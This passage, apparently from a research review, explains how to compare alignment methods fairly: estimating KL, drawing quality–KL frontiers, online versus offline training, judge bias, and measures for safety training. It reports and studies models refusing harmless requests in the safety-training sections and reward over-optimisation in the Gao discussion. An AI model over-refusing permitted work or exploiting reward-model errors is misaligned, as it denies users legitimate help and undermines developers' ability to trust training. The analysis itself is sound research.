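Second place went to AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW. But its developers had set the new component to phase in over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted at most about 113,000. The component barely took effect, so the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. Another version that did use the component came twelfth. Researchers who compare alignment methods should therefore check that the winning configuration uses what the method adds. For example, a β-DPO run with α near zero hardly adapts beta, so its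 success is little evidence that adaptive betas help.

The report also separates the effect of tuning from the effect of code. Two versions of Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42. Changing the hyperparameters accounted for 0.11 of the difference, and changing the software framework and dividing the work among GPUs accounted for the other 0.03.

### How to estimate KL and draw the frontier

A quality–KL frontier shows the best quality a method reaches at each KL divergence. It can include checkpoints from within a run as well as finished models, so the 19 configurations in the example, with five checkpoints each, would give 95 points per method.

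To estimate KL, researchers sample one response to each of many prompts from the trained model and average log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If the first response has a log-probability of −118 nats under the trained model and −126 under the reference model, the difference is 8. If the figures for the second response are −95 and −93, the difference is −2, and the average of the two differences is 3 nats. Single differences can be negative even though the true KL never is. With a standard deviation of 20 nats between responses, 256 samples leave a standard error of 1.25 nats, which is good enough at a KL of 50 but not at a KL of 2. A less noisy estimate uses the same responses but sums the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position.

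The samples used to estimate KL have to come from the trained model's own probabilities. Ahrabian and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their published KL values are averages over a different distribution. They also capped responses at 256 tokens. Longer responses accumulate more KL, so it helps to report KL per token and mean response length alongside the total.

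A frontier, like a best score, rises as researchers try more configurations, even when the method is no better. They can reduce this effect by choosing the frontier models on validation prompts, plotting those models' scores on test prompts, and using the same number of points for each method.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns whether a model should learn from its own newly generated responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so the methods differed only in where the responses came from.

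They first had a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabel four public datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline models trained directly on these pairs. For online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged the responses that the language model wrote during training. Both the language model and this judge had 770 million parameters. The gold model compared the results with a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts, and Tang and colleagues estimated KL from 256 prompts with one response each. (The paper prints the ratio in the KL formula upside down, and IPO's target margin as beta/2, which contradicts its statement that a larger beta regularises more. Both are presumably slips.)

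In both cases quality rose and then fell as KL increased. At the same KL, the online models were generally better, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest on summaries and helpfulness.

The uneven tuning favoured offline training, which still performed worse. Tang and colleagues used one configuration throughout for online training, but pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three betas and two training lengths, up to 18 combinations. Earlier work had tuned the online settings extensively on the summary task, so the other three datasets give a fairer comparison.

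Saving all the responses from online training, shuffling them and training offline on the result hardly narrowed the gap between online and offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Offline training on responses from the finished online models also gave low win rates, even though those responses were much better than the original ones. Offline training did improve when the data was close to what the starting model itself would write. This supports training DPO on fresh responses from its starting model before comparing it with PPO.

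The choice of offline loss seems to matter less. *Generalized Preference Optimization* found that different offline losses produced similar curves and peaked at similar quality and KL. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesises that online methods do better because regularisation is poor when training uses only old responses.

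Tang and colleagues didn't equalise computing time, and online runs need more of it, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing time can't tell from their result which method to choose. The models were also small and are now old.

### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows slowly with n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

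KL divergence from the reference model can increase without any improvement in quality. If the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the trained model opens all of them that way, the divergence is at least 4.6 nats, though quality may be unchanged. Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

When Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score. DPO has no separate proxy reward, and the scale of its implicit reward depends on beta. A reward model trained on the same pairs could score every method's responses, but a method trained against that reward model might exploit its errors.

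The warning weakens some conclusions from a frontier more than others. If one method needs twice as much KL for the same effect, its curve stretches sideways but its peak stays at the same height. The higher online peaks therefore don't depend on how much KL each method uses. The lead at equal KL shows only that online training gained more quality for the same departure from the reference model, which is still useful to someone who wants to change a model as little as possible. But KL is only a rough guide to side effects, so direct tests are a better way to check for lost abilities.

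### Length and judges

A fair comparison includes win rates with and without length correction, and the mean length of the responses. Length correction does not remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for a certain format or for whichever answer comes first. Showing the judge each pair in both orders deals with the order bias. It is also safer to use a judge that had no part in labelling the training data, since the trained model can learn the labeller's quirks.

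People should check at least a sample of a model's judgements. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,920 responses that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had also judged. The experts and the model agreed on 98.4% of judgements about safety and 84.8% of judgements about whether a refusal offered a constructive alternative. High overall agreement can still hide a bias if most of the errors favour one method, so researchers should calculate agreement separately for each method.

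### Measures for safety training

Evaluating safety training requires at least three measures: how often the model complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how much general ability it has lost. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the first measure, and so does one that produces only gibberish.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, report all three. They trained eight base models with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO (a DPO variant that uses safety labels) and their own loss, Suan. In Suan, beta multiplies a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO and SafeDPO greatly reduced harmful compliance, but the models refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. IPO avoided needless refusals but made the models only slightly safer. Suan came close to DPO on harmful compliance without the extra refusals or worse answers.

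The main comparison used published default settings for the other losses but chose Suan's two settings through experiments. DPO and IPO may simply have ended at different distances from the reference model, which could produce much the same pattern. The Llama 3.1 experiments tested DPO, SafeDPO and Suan at the same betas, and Suan had fewer needless refusals and better answers throughout. This is better evidence, although the same beta doesn't mean the same regularisation strength in Suan as in DPO. At a beta of 0.01, DPO's answers broke down so badly that its rate of harmful compliance was meaningless.

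Other settings can also improve one measure while worsening another. *QA-LIGN* (2025) notes that a smaller batch may make DPO safer but makes it less helpful on innocent prompts. It also trained its DPO baseline both for as many steps as the new method and for eight times as many, a useful check that few comparisons include. Janiak and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO but tuned only PPO's KL penalty. They kept PPO's KL below 6 because needless refusals rose steeply beyond that. They made no such adjustment for the other three methods, so PPO had an advantage on needless refusals.

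Several recent comparisons list only one setting for DPO. *HARC* (2026) and *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) both used a beta of 0.1, the second with a single seed. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a beta of 0.01 and added a supervised term, but it tried two extra configurations of supervised fine-tuning. Where DPO loses in such comparisons, a different beta might have changed the result.

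Training metrics cannot replace reading what the model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Portuguese model safer with DPO. In one attempt, the model learned to separate the training pairs almost perfectly, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Even with so small a sample, a true refusal rate above about 17% is unlikely.

Averaging the measures can hide a trade-off. If a lower beta cuts harmful compliance by ten points and raises needless refusals by ten, the average doesn't change. It is better to set limits on needless refusals and loss of ability in advance, and then compare the lowest rate of harmful compliance that each method reaches within them. *HARC* sets one such limit, requiring a model to keep 90% of its original IFEval score. Plain supervised fine-tuning with the same budget did not meet it, as the score fell from 0.69 to between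 0.46 and 0.58. Applying such limits to every configuration in a search would show whether a method is safer than DPO or only strikes a different balance in the same trade-off.
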